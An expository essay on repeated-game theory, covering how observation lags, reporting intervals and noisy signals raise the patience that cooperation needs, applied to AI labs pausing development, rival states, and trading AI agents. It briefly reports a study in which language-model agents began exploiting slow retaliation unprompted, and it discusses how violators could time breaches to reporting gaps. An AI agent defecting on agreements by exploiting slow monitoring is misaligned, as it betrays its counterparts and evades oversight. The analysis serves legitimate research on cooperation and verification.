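# Sustaining cooperation among AI agents when verification of behaviour is delayed

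## Repeated games, monitoring and the AI actors involved

Cooperation is hard to sustain when each party could gain by breaking an arrangement that benefits them all, and harder when a breach may stay hidden for months. Game theorists study this problem with repeated games, models in which the same players face the same choice many times and can base each decision on what they know of the others' past behaviour. Economists use these models to study price-fixing cartels, dealings between firms and their suppliers, and the credibility of governments. Researchers now also apply them to AI, where the players may be software agents that trade with one another, the companies that build advanced systems, or the states in which those companies operate.

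On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI developers published a short open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. An early copy carried 1,171 names, and Willison (2026) gave the figure as 1,324 on 2 August. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed. Nolan (2026) pointed out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They wanted the option to do so, and a government's help, because each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". That is a little weaker than claiming that no company could slow down alone. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, went further in a personal comment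 published with the letter, writing that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, called the AI labs' situation "the classic prisoner's dilemma". That label is a claim about what each company would gain or lose in four different situations, so it needs numbers to support it.

### The dilemma in numbers

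In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate (keep to a jointly beneficial course of action) or defect (depart from it for private gain). The payoffs below apply throughout, with the row player's payoff listed first in each cell.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose two rival companies each choose between cooperating, which means pausing, and defecting, which means racing ahead. If its rival pauses, a company gets 3 by pausing too and 5 by racing. If its rival races, the company gets 0 by pausing and 1 by racing. Racing gives a higher payoff whatever the rival does, so both companies race and get 1 each, although both would have got 3 by pausing. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing its own choice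 alone.

The later analysis relies mainly on two differences between these payoffs. The gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection is π = 3 − 1 = 2 per period. The extra gain from defecting while the other player cooperates is g = 5 − 3 = 2. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in effect said that π is positive when he told reporters that pacing was "in everyone's interest". The competitive pressure in the letter corresponds to g and to the payoff of 0 that a company receives if it pauses while its rival does not.

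### What repetition adds

If two players will meet again, defecting today can reduce the defector's later payoffs. How much that loss matters now depends on the discount factor, δ, which is the weight a player gives to a payoff one period later. At δ = 0.9, a payoff of 10 in the next period is worth 9 now. δ can also include the chance that there will be no next period. A player who values next year's payoffs at 95% of this year's, and who sees a 10% risk that the relationship ends in the meantime, has an effective δ of 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) notes that the mathematics hardly changes between the two interpretations. The second may matter more for AI developers, because a company that expects somebody to take a permanent lead soon has a low δ even if its shareholders are patient.

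A trigger strategy is a plan to cooperate until specified evidence of defection appears, and then to punish. Under the harshest version, grim trigger, a player responds to a single defection by defecting forever. John Nash described grim trigger in the early 1950s, in comments on a draft report about the first prisoner's dilemma experiment, in which two of the researchers' colleagues played the game a hundred times in a row.

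Take two players who both follow grim trigger and who see each other's moves exactly and at once. A player who keeps cooperating gets 3 in every period, which is worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. A player who defects gets 5 now and 1 in every later period, worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation holds if

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying through by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so **δ ≥ 0.5**. In general, the condition is δ ≥ g/(g + π), so the threshold depends only on the ratio of the temptation g to the benefit π. If g were 4 and π still 2, the threshold would rise to two thirds.

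No threat can sustain unbroken mutual cooperation in this game if δ is below 0.5, because a player can always secure at least 1 per period by defecting. Milder punishments work only if players are more patient. If the players defect for a fixed number of periods after a breach and then return to cooperation, one period of punishment is never enough, because the 2 lost next period is worth less than the 2 gained now. Two periods are enough if δ is at least 0.62, and three if it is at least 0.54. Tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move and won the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, requires δ of at least two thirds to deter a player from defecting once and then going back to cooperating.

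A threat also has to be credible, meaning that the punisher must want to carry it out when the time comes. Grim trigger's threat is credible because mutual defection is already an equilibrium of the single game, so a player who expects the other to defect forever can do no better than to defect too. Tit for tat's threat is generally not credible, because if the other player defects once by mistake, a player may do better to keep cooperating than to retaliate and set off a round of alternating defections.

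The calculation also assumes that nobody knows when the game will end. If both players know which period is last, they defect in it, since nothing can follow. They then have no reason to cooperate in the period before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) notes that people nevertheless often cooperate in long finite games. A small doubt about whether the other player is strictly rational can be enough to make cooperation sensible.

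Grim trigger is one of many strategies that can sustain cooperation. The folk theorem shows more generally that sufficiently patient players can sustain a wide range of payoffs in equilibrium, including cooperative ones. James Friedman proved that patient players can sustain any outcome that gives everyone more than an equilibrium of the one-shot game, by threatening to return to that equilibrium. Fudenberg and Maskin extended this, for two players, to every feasible outcome that gives each player more than it could guarantee itself against an opponent trying to minimise its payoff. In the running example, that guaranteed minimum is 1.

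The range includes an arrangement in which two players take turns defecting while the other cooperates. This can hold from δ = 0.25, well below what steady cooperation needs, but it yields an average of 2.5 per period, compared with 3 for steady cooperation. Permanent mutual defection also remains an equilibrium however patient the players are. The theorem shows only which outcomes are possible, so two AI developers who met all of its conditions could still race if each expected the other to.

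### What the players see

So far, each player has seen everything immediately. The MIT lecture slides *Repeated Games with Public Monitoring* (Wolitzky, 2024) list the general requirements for cooperation: patience, credible rewards and punishments, and enough information to base those rewards and punishments on what players actually did. Game theorists sort that information into three types.

Under *perfect monitoring*, every player learns exactly what the others did, at once or after a lag. Under *public monitoring*, all players see the same signal, which may be noisy. Wolitzky's example is a group of firms that secretly choose how much to produce and then see the market price. A low price may mean a firm overproduced or only that demand was weak, but every firm sees the same price and knows that the others see it. An inspectorate that published one report on all AI developers would create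 this kind of monitoring.

Under *private monitoring*, each player sees a different signal, or sees it at a different time, and does not know what the others saw. An example is when firms set prices and each observes only its own sales. AI companies that judge their rivals from leaks, job advertisements and the quality of released products face roughly this situation. Private monitoring is much harder to analyse, and Kandori (2001), in *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, traced the difficulty to the lack of common information. A company that starts to punish cannot be sure that anyone else saw a reason for it, and others may mistake the punishment for a new breach.

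### Three sources of delay

The delay before a consequence arrives is separate from the accuracy of the evidence. This delay has three parts, and different remedies shorten them.

Suppose a developer starts a forbidden training run on 1 January, and an inspectorate receives electricity records that reveal the run on 1 February. This month is the *observation lag*, the time between an action and the arrival of the first evidence about it. The inspectorate reports to the other parties once a quarter, and its next report is due on 1 April. The *reporting interval*, the time between one report and the next, is therefore three months, and it adds two months of waiting here. The other parties then need until 1 May to agree on a response and restart their own training. That month is the *response lag*, the time between when they receive the evidence and when the violator faces the consequence.

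The breach has gone unanswered for four months, and better meters would shorten only the first. The reporting interval adds one day of delay if evidence arrives the day before a report, but almost three months if it arrives the day after. This timing may be luck, but a violator who knows the calendar can aim for the longer delay. The violator keeps collecting g until the breach is answered, so the longer the delay, the more patient agents must be to sustain cooperation.

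*Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) shows that faster interaction and reporting do not always make cooperation easier. It distinguishes the effects of a lower interest rate, a shorter period over which players must stick to an action, and a shorter lag in reporting accumulated information. These effects are the same under perfect monitoring but differ under imperfect monitoring.

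### Agents, companies and states

The theory leaves "player", "action", "period" and "punishment" blank. How one fills them in for AI decides which results apply.

For software agents that deal with one another, an action might be delivering what was promised in a trade or taking no more than an agreed share of a common resource. A period is one transaction or one round, and may last seconds. Punishments range from refusing further business to formal sanctions. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a simulated marketplace of 18 agents in which researchers tried costly sanctions and a court that checked complaints against a public ledger.

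In a repeated game between AI agents, it can be unclear who the player is. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, observe that people can copy, branch and fine-tune an agent, so it may have no single future self, or may place no particular weight on the reputation of whatever continues it. In that case there is little future payoff for the discount factor to apply to. To give their agents a future worth protecting, Perrault and Wilder put them in a simulated environment where each instance pays ten credits a round for its computing, and where the platform permanently shuts down any instance whose balance falls below zero. Even so, they found that changing how they framed the task could alter behaviour dramatically. In *CoopEval* (2026), a set of tests of language models in social dilemmas, reputation systems worked better when further rounds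 were less likely, which is even more surprising given the theory. Where an operator can retire a punished agent and launch a copy under a new name, it may make more sense to treat the operator as the player and the agent as its instrument.

**Companies.** *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) directly models the situation in the letter. Each of two firms chooses a development speed at every moment, from zero (a pause) to one (a full race). If the more advanced firm gets too far ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. The punishment for breaking a joint slowdown is a return to mutual racing. Time in the model is continuous, so the time a rival needs to notice a breach takes the place of a fixed period. When firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, a longer wait before deployment lets a cheat build a bigger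 lead, which makes the slowdown harder to sustain.

Racing to punish a rival also endangers the punisher. Fudenberg and Koh find that perpetual racing cannot be an equilibrium when the risk of disaster is high enough, so a threat to race for ever would not be credible there. In their model, firms can then pace themselves without the threat, because the danger deters them from racing. The threat is useful at intermediate levels of risk, where racing and pacing are both equilibria.

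Companies are also subject to governments, which can change the payoffs. In the running example, a prompt and certain fine of more than 2 would make pausing the better choice whatever the rival did, with no need for patience or retaliation. Nolan's sources described labs that wanted something similar, a neutral party to verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules.

**States.** Governments have no such authority above them, so agreements between them must be self-enforcing. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival powers that agree to pause frontier development. In each period, which runs from one public review date to the next, a power either keeps the pause or advances in secret. The punishment is to restart development. Gan also includes an implementation delay, the time a government needs to act on a finding, which corresponds to the response lag. The punishment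 is credible in the model because Gan assumes that recovering a strategic position is worth the added cost and risk of restarting.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites earlier work arguing that the race between states or companies is a "trust dilemma" rather than a prisoner's dilemma, meaning that each side's best reply to restraint is restraint. The running example becomes a trust dilemma if the payoff from racing alone is 2 instead of 5. A player who expects the other to pause should then pause as well, and g is negative. Patience no longer matters, but confidence in the other player does, because pausing is the better choice only for a player who thinks the other is at least 50% likely to pause.

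Public statements are not enough to determine which game the companies are playing. At Davos in January 2026, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, both indicated that they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. This implies that they prefer a joint pause to a joint race, which is true of players in both games, but we cannot infer from it what either company would do if it could race undetected while the others paused.

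Delay also does damage in a trust dilemma, where it hides a player's restraint rather than the breach it hides in a prisoner's dilemma. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which quotes the Davos exchange, studies two firms that can each stop for good, but each learns that the other has stopped only after a random lag. If the risk of disaster is high, each firm would stop provided the other did. But when firms learn of a stop slowly enough, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. These equilibria disappear if each firm immediately sees what the other has done.

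## How a delay in observation raises the patience that cooperation needs

In the running example, grim trigger's threshold of δ ≥ 0.5 applies when a violator profits for only one period. If the evidence comes late, the violator profits for several periods, and the threshold rises.

### The lag threshold

Suppose two players follow grim trigger and each learns exactly what the other did, but K periods late. If one defects in period 0, the other finds out at the end of period K and can first respond in period K + 1. A single defection triggers the same punishment as a longer breach, so the violator does best to keep defecting, getting 5 in each of the K + 1 periods from 0 to K and 1 in every period after that.

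This plan is worth (5 − 4δ^(K+1))/(1 − δ), compared with 3/(1 − δ) for cooperating. Cooperation therefore holds if 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ^(K+1), which means that δ^(K+1) must be at least 0.5. With other payoffs, the violator gains g in each of the first K + 1 periods and loses π in every later one, and the condition becomes

**δ^(K+1) ≥ g/(π + g).**

When K is zero, the condition reduces to the one for immediate monitoring. The reason for a late response doesn't affect the formula, so a month spent waiting for electricity records raises the patience needed by as much as a month spent agreeing on what to do about them.

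At δ = 0.9, cooperation survives a lag of five periods, because 0.9^6 is 0.53, but fails at six, because 0.9^7 is 0.48. A harsher threat would not help, since a violator can earn 5 per period until others detect the violation, and can guarantee itself at least 1 per period afterwards. The table shows the longest lag, in periods, that steady cooperation survives when π is 2.

| δ | g = 1 | g = 2 | g = 4 |
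|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 12 | 6 |
| 0.99 | 108 | 67 | 39 |

Patience (δ) matters more here than temptation (g). Raising δ from 0.9 to 0.99 lets a breach last about ten times as long before cooperation breaks down, while cutting g from 4 to 1 lets it last only about 2.7 times as long.

Delay also makes mild punishments less effective. At δ = 0.9, with the original payoffs, two periods of mutual defection are enough to deter a breach if there is no lag. A lag of three periods raises the number needed to eight, and a lag of five raises it to 21. Both players earn less during those periods, so deterring the same breach after a long lag requires the threat of much larger losses for both.

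The derivation ignores two possibilities that could matter in practice. First, a victim may notice its own losses. In the running example, a cooperator gets 0 instead of 3 when the other player defects, which would reveal the breach at once. *Delayed Perfect Monitoring in Repeated Games* (Kinateder, 2009) handles this by assuming that players also learn their own payoffs late. That seems reasonable for a rival's secret training run, which may not visibly harm a competitor until a product appears. Second, a cheat's advantage may grow while the breach stays hidden, as it does in Fudenberg and Koh's model of a joint slowdown. The derivation holds g constant, so in that case the tolerable lag is shorter than the formula gives.

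### The condition in continuous time

Counting periods is awkward when different players act at different speeds. Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce use a version in continuous time. Let r be the interest rate per year, including any yearly risk that the relationship ends, and let L be the time in years from the start of a breach to the response. A payoff that arrives after L years is worth e^(−rL) as much as one today, so the condition becomes

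**r × L ≤ ln(1 + π/g).**

In the running example, π equals g, so the right-hand side is ln 2, or about 0.69. Players who discount at 10% a year could wait almost seven years to respond. At 100% a year, which might describe a company that expects somebody to take a permanent lead soon, they could wait about eight months. The delay in responding to the training run, from January to May, would be tolerable at any r up to about 2.1, the rate at which next year's payoffs are worth one eighth of this year's. But if the temptation were ten times the benefit from cooperation, the maximum r would fall to 0.29.

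Economists have long used the same arithmetic for cartels. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, considers two firms that share a market at a high price. A firm that undercuts the other takes the whole profit instead of half, until a price war reduces profits to zero. If a cheat can profit for T periods before its rival reacts, collusion requires δ of at least (1/2)^(1/T). This is the same threshold as in the running example, because in both cases the gain from cheating equals the gain from cooperating.

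The report also shows that collusion is harder with more firms, because each gives up a smaller share by cheating and has more to capture. With n firms and immediate reactions, δ must be at least 1 − 1/n. Together, the two results imply that at δ = 0.9, two firms can sustain collusion even if a cheat profits for six periods before the others retaliate. Three firms can sustain it if the cheat profits for up to three periods, and ten firms for only one, which leaves no room for delay. The US government has used bulk purchases of vaccines to make collusion harder. Larger and less frequent auctions gave each bidder more to gain from undercutting its rivals and slowed retaliation.

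Real cartels have nevertheless operated with long delays. *Cheap talk, monitoring and collusion* (Spector, 2020) describes several whose members exchanged sales figures every week or month but could check them against reliable data only about a year later. The agribusiness company ADM, for example, reported its citric acid sales to a trade association monthly, and Swiss accountants audited the figures once a year. The formula suggests that a year is not especially long for a small cartel, since two firms could sustain collusion at any interest rate up to 69%, and five firms at any rate up to 22%.

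In Spector's model, the firms have a reason to make monthly reports that nobody can check yet, because the later audit makes those reports believable. A firm that lies is certain to be found out eventually, so sufficiently patient firms tell the truth, and the price war that would punish a lie never happens. The early reports then let the firms quickly correct unexpected swings in market share, where they might otherwise have resorted to price wars. AI developers could perhaps do something similar by declaring their computing use monthly, even if inspectors could confirm the declarations only once a year.

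### Splitting the game into threads

The discussion so far covers only one strategy and one outcome. In *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags*, Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers (2011) proved a more general result. If everyone knows that all evidence about a period arrives within K periods, then any payoffs that sufficiently patient players can sustain in equilibrium without a lag can also be sustained with one, although the players may need to be more patient.

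The proof divides the game into K + 1 interleaved games, called threads. Take monthly moves and a lag of two months, so that there are three threads:

- January, April, July and October
- February, May, August and November
- March, June, September and December

By April, every player has seen what happened in January. Each player then follows its original strategy as if January had been the previous month, and ignores anything it has learned about February and March. This splits the game into three threads, one of which runs through January, April, July and so on. Each thread is the original game without a lag, except that moves are three months apart instead of one. Its discount factor is therefore δ^3, or δ^(K+1) for a lag of K months.

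No thread affects any other, so a player who cannot gain by deviating in any single thread cannot gain by deviating in several at once. An outcome that needs a discount factor of at least d without the lag is therefore an equilibrium with the lag whenever δ^(K+1) ≥ d, which means δ is at least the (K+1)th root of d. In the running example, d is 0.5 for cooperation, and the threads give the same threshold as the direct calculation.

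With threads, a player who learns that the other defected in January retaliates in April, July and October but keeps cooperating in all the other months. Few real organisations would do this, but the construction is useful because it works for any equilibrium. For instance, the arrangement in which two players take turns defecting needs a δ of only 0.25 without a lag, so at δ = 0.9 it can be sustained with a lag of 12 periods, while steady cooperation fails at much shorter lags.

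The theorem also allows any kind of evidence, whether exact or noisy, and whether the players all see the same signal or each see a different one. But each piece of evidence must carry a date, so that players know which thread it belongs to. Fudenberg and colleagues give the example of two friends who post each other gifts, where the postmark supplies the date. The lag must also be bounded. If evidence can take arbitrarily long or never arrive, and players do not know when the others received it, the threads no longer reproduce the original game exactly and the proofs need further assumptions.

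### Why patience has to come first

The theorem shows that for any given lag, some level of patience is high enough to sustain cooperation. Delay still matters, because the required level approaches 1 as the lag grows. In the running example, δ must be at least 0.944 for a lag of 11 periods and 0.993 for a lag of 99.

For any given δ below 1, however, δ^(K+1) shrinks towards zero as K grows, so a long enough lag destroys cooperation. Players with a δ of 0.99 are very patient by most standards, yet even they cannot sustain cooperation with a lag of 68 periods. This limit matters for AI developers and governments because their patience is more or less fixed, but they can choose how quickly to inspect and respond.

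In their more general models, where lags are random and unbounded, Fudenberg and colleagues leave open how fast lags could lengthen as players become more patient. When the lag is fixed and known, the formula implies that the longest tolerable lag grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − δ), so halving the per-period discount, 1 − δ, about doubles it.

### When some players see sooner than others

An inspector in the same building may learn of a breach months before a foreign government does. Kinateder studies games in which every player eventually sees every action perfectly, but the delay can differ for each pair of players. In a network where news travels one link per period, for example, the delay between two players is the distance between them.

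His main example is a three-player prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 3 if all cooperate and 1 if all defect. A lone defector gets 4, two defectors get 2 each, and a cooperator gets 0 if anyone defects. If everyone sees every action immediately, grim trigger sustains cooperation when δ is at least one third.

Now suppose that players 1 and 3 see each other's actions one period late, while all other observation is immediate. If player 1 defects, it gets 4. In the next period only player 2 retaliates, so player 1 gets 2. Player 3 then also retaliates, and player 1 gets 1 from then on. Deterring this requires 2δ + δ² ≥ 1, which raises the threshold for players 1 and 3 to about 0.414. Player 2's threshold remains one third, since nobody sees player 2's actions late.

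If the slowest observer instead takes d periods, where d = 1 means no lag, the condition becomes 2δ + δ^d ≥ 1. The threshold for δ stays below 0.5 however large d is, provided that at least one other player sees each player's moves immediately. If all three players had to wait 12 periods to respond, the threshold would be 0.91.

One prompt observer can thus provide most of the deterrence, though this depends on how much damage it can inflict alone. In Kinateder's game, a single retaliator cuts the violator's payoff from 4 to 2, below the 3 it would have got by cooperating. If a lone retaliator could only cut the payoff to 3 or 3.5, the violator would lose nothing until the slower players joined in, and the patience threshold would rise towards 1 as their delay grew. A local inspector that sees everything but cannot impose a real penalty would not help much.

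For general games, Kinateder proves that the folk theorem still holds with such delays. In his strategies, players who learn of a breach early carry on as agreed until the news must have reached everyone, and then all of them punish together. Punishing can lower a player's own payoff, so a later phase rewards those who took part. For less patient players, the delay can shrink the set of equilibria. In the three-player example, grim trigger would sustain cooperation at a δ of 0.4 under immediate monitoring but not with the one-period lag.

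In this model, information spreads without players having to pass it on. When players must pass it on themselves, they may gain by lying, as Kinateder notes from his own work on communication in networks. Other theorists have studied players who observe only their neighbours' moves and must learn about the rest from messages. *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* (2025) lists several of their results.

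### Games whose state changes

In many real situations, unlike in a repeated game, players' actions change the choices and payoffs they face later. For example, a company with a technical lead faces different choices from one that is level with its rivals.

Berwanger and van den Bogaard (2015), in *Games with Delays*, extend the idea of threads to games that move between a finite number of states, each with its own payoffs. The players' actions determine which state comes next. Every player always knows the current state, but evidence about the actions that led there arrives after a delay, which has a fixed upper limit.

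The monthly schedule does not work here because January's moves might have led to a state that called for a particular response, but by April the game could be in another state where that response makes no sense. The players therefore pause each thread until the game returns to the state in which the thread stopped. They keep one thread for each state and one spare. In each period they continue a thread that is waiting at the current state and whose evidence has arrived. If the game could return to a state before that evidence was in, the proof adds a hidden counter so that early and late visits count as visits to different states. The actual game is a patchwork of these threads, which is why the paper calls its method "a Frankenstein approach".

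The result is weaker than the one for ordinary repeated games. A thread may wait indefinitely for its state to recur, so no discount factor like δ^(K+1) describes the gap between its moves. Berwanger and van den Bogaard therefore assume that players care only about the long run, for example their average payoff over an infinite future. A defection in a thread that never resumes may go unpunished, but the gain from it is finite and does not affect that average.

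If the players discount future payoffs, that gain could be decisive. The theorem also covers only payoffs that the players can reach from every starting state. A race in which one company can establish a permanent lead fits neither assumption well, because the breach may pay off in a state to which the players never return.

### Faster agents and fixed calendar lags

AI agents can act far more often than the people who check on them. Suppose two agents trade once an hour and an auditor reports each trade 24 hours later. The lag is 24 moves, so a cheat profits for 25 moves before the other agent can respond. If the agents trade once a second instead, the same 24-hour lag is 86,400 moves. Whether this ruins cooperation depends on how the discount factor δ changes when the agents trade more often.

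Suppose the agents' operators value calendar time as they did before, and δ was 0.99 per hour. The discount factor per second is then 0.99^(1/3600), which is extremely close to 1. A punishment that follows 25 hourly moves has a weight of 0.99^25, or 0.778. With moves every second, the punishment comes after 24 hours and one second and has a weight of 0.786. Cooperation becomes very slightly easier because the agents no longer have to wait an hour for their next move once the report arrives. Changes in the payoffs don't affect this result as long as g and π grow or shrink in the same proportion.

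In general, if moves are Δ years apart and evidence takes a further ℓ years, the condition is r × (Δ + ℓ) ≤ ln(1 + π/g). Acting faster reduces Δ but not ℓ. This is why shorter periods do not provide the patience that a folk theorem requires. They bring δ closer to 1, but a fixed calendar lag then covers more periods, and the two effects cancel.

That holds only while the evidence is accurate. When signals are noisy, faster play can also leave less information in each period. In *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023) derive a limit on players' incentives that depends on both patience and the precision of the signals.

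Faster trading is much more dangerous to cooperation if it shortens the agents' future in calendar time. Suppose each trade has a one in a thousand chance of being an agent's last, perhaps because its operator replaces it after a certain amount of use, and ignore any other discounting. With hourly trades, an agent has a 97.5% chance of surviving the 25 trades before it can be punished. With trades every second, it has practically no chance of surviving the 86,401 trades before punishment, so the threat of punishment doesn't deter it. The effective r has risen 3,600-fold, even though the audit takes no longer than before.

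Even a short delay can span several of an agent's decisions. In *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays*, Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata (2026) had language-model agents play for the running example's payoffs, with a decision every second. At a delay of five seconds, the agents began to exploit slow retaliation without being told to.

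## What noisy signals cost even patient players

So far we have assumed that evidence arrives late but is always correct. But evidence about a rival is often ambiguous. For example, a jump in a data centre's electricity use may come from a secret training run or from a busy month of serving customers. Players can gain by cheating if others ignore such signals, but anyone who acts on them will sometimes punish a player who did nothing wrong.

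### Price wars without cheating

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) gives the classic model of this problem. Several firms agree to limit output to keep the price high. As in Wolitzky's example of public monitoring, they see only the market price, not each other's output or the state of demand. They therefore agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price falls below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed number of periods, then resume colluding.

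A firm that secretly produces more earns more today but makes a price war more likely. In equilibrium the two effects balance, so nobody cheats. Price wars still break out because demand is sometimes weak. Every firm can work out that the others kept to the agreement and that weak demand alone caused the low price, yet they all fight the price war. If they excused low prices they attributed to weak demand, the threat of a price war would no longer deter overproduction. As with grim trigger, the threat is credible because ordinary competition is an equilibrium of the game played once.

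In this model, repeated price wars are part of how a stable cartel works, whereas economists had tended to read them as a sign that a cartel kept falling apart. Green and Porter thought the American railways of the 1880s were an example. Porter's estimates for the rail freight cartel roughly match a 2.5% chance each week that the price falls below the trigger, followed by ten weeks of price war. That is about one price war a year, so a cartel in which nobody cheats would spend about a fifth of its time in price wars.

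Porter also found that under the best agreement of this kind, firms produce more than a monopolist would, even in normal times. They give up some profit, but each has less to gain from cheating, so price wars can be rarer or shorter. By the same reasoning, a partial slowdown in AI development could be worth more than a full pause if it left each developer much less tempted to cheat.

### The price of a false alarm

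Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce derived a simple formula for how much payoff players lose to false alarms. Suppose that at the end of each period both players see either a "failure" signal or nothing. A failure has a probability of 0.1 if both cooperated and 0.3 if one of them defected. The *likelihood ratio*, l, is the probability of a failure after defection divided by its probability after cooperation, so here l is 3.

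It helps to measure payoffs from the level of mutual defection, so that cooperation is worth π = 2 per period and mutual defection is worth 0. After a failure, the players hold a public lottery and switch to permanent mutual defection with probability α. Otherwise they carry on cooperating. Let v be the average payoff per period from this plan, with a weight of 1 − δ on the current period and δ on everything after it. Then

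v = (1 − δ)π + δ(1 − 0.1α)v.

A player who defects once gains g in the current period and raises the probability of a failure by 0.2. The plan deters this if

(1 − δ)g ≤ δ × 0.2α × v.

Punishment hurts both players, so they want the smallest α that still deters, which makes the two sides equal. The expected loss from false alarms in the first equation, δ × 0.1α × v, is then half of (1 − δ)g, and v = π − g/2 = 1. With other probabilities, the same steps give

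**v = π − g/(l − 1).**

False alarms thus reduce the value of cooperation from 2 to 1. In the original payoffs, each player averages 2 per period instead of 3, even though neither ever cheats. No other plan that starts with mutual cooperation and always treats the players alike can do better. A failure must lower both players' future payoffs by at least this much to deter defection, and the future after a good signal cannot be worth more than the best such plan.

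The formula does not contain δ. More patient players can punish less often, but they lose more from each punishment because they care more about the future it destroys. At δ = 0.95, they must end cooperation after about 53% of failures, and it lasts 19 periods on average. At δ = 0.99, those figures are about 10% and 99 periods. The plan is worth 1 per period in both cases. However, it works only if players are patient enough. Since α cannot exceed 1, δ must be at least 10/11, or about 0.91, compared with 0.5 when evidence is exact.

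The payoff is positive only if l is greater than 1 + g/π, which is 2 in the running example. If l is at or below this threshold, false alarms cancel the entire gain from cooperation, however patient the players are. The table gives the best symmetric payoff when π is 2, with 0 meaning that cooperation fails.

| Likelihood ratio | g = 1 | g = 2 | g = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
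| 5 | 1.75 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 11 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.6 |

A high detection rate can therefore be misleading. A monitor that catches 90% of breaches but raises a false alarm in 45% of honest periods has a likelihood ratio of 2 and supports no cooperation here. A monitor that catches 3% of breaches but raises a false alarm in 0.1% of honest periods has a ratio of 30. Players with a δ of at least 0.973 could use it to get 1.93 out of a possible 2.

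### Punishing the right player

In the model of cartels, a low price does not show which firm overproduced, and Green and Porter assumed that the firms could not punish one firm alone anyway, so punishment hurts them all. However, Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994) proved in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* that, under certain conditions on the signals, sufficiently patient players can get as close as they like to full cooperation, even though each signal remains just as noisy.

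The central condition is that, for any two players, no deviation by one produces the same probabilities of public signals as a deviation by the other. This condition fails at mutual cooperation because a defection by either player raises the probability of the failure signal from 0.1 to 0.3, so players cannot tell from the signal who defected.

Suppose instead that players A and B each have their own alarm, with the same probabilities of 0.1 and 0.3. When A's alarm sounds, the players can move some future payoff from A to B, for example by having A cooperate for a while as B defects. If A was innocent, A still loses, but B gains, and B's false alarms will benefit A just as often. Under symmetric punishment, both players lose.

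These transfers slightly lower the players' combined payoff. When A cooperates and B defects, they get 5 in total, which is less than the 6 from mutual cooperation but far more than the 2 from mutual defection. Patient players can avoid most of this loss by keeping a running tally, in which an alarm against A cancels an earlier one against B, and making transfers only when the tally becomes lopsided. The transfer that each alarm requires also shrinks as players become more patient. An alarm against A must lower A's average future payoff by about 1.1 at δ = 0.9, but only by 0.1 at δ = 0.99. A key lemma in the proof shows that players can create the incentives they need entirely through such transfers. Songzi Du later found an error in the argument for that lemma, and *Erratum*, by Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, gives a correct argument.

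A memo on the theorem, *Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (Econometrica 1994)* (2010), quotes the three economists' view that equilibria like Green and Porter's are inefficient "only because they are symmetric". Allowing equilibria that treat the firms even slightly differently restores the folk theorem. The number of possible public signals also matters, because almost any game has a suitable combination of actions if there are at least as many signals as the two players have actions in total, which is four in a prisoner's dilemma. A price can take many values, so it may carry enough information, but a signal with only two values, failure or no failure, does not meet this condition.

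Unequal treatment can help even with a signal that crude. *An algorithm for two-player repeated games with imperfect public monitoring* (Karabegovic, 2024) computes the possible payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma where π is 2 and g is 1. A bad signal has a probability of one third if both players cooperate and one half if one defects. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1.5, the point at which the symmetric formula gives zero. At δ = 0.9, the algorithm still leaves a range of payoffs above mutual defection, which could only come from treating the players differently. The algorithm gives an upper limit, so the true range may be smaller. At δ = 0.8 or less, only mutual defection remains. With exact evidence, mutual cooperation in the same game would need a δ of only one third.

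Michihiro Kandori proved in 1992 that, under public monitoring, making the public signal more informative never shrinks the set of equilibrium payoffs. One signal is more informative than another in his sense if adding random noise to the first reproduces the second. Players with the better signal could add that noise themselves, so they can do anything that players with the worse signal could do. The result compares signals that arrive at the same time, so it does not rule out a benefit from releasing the same evidence later.

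### A limit on every arrangement

The folk theorem fixes the quality of the signals and then lets patience grow without limit. Players with limited patience need to know how the two trade off. Sugaya and Wolitzky proved that every equilibrium satisfies

**deviation gain ≤ √[δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × payoff variance].**

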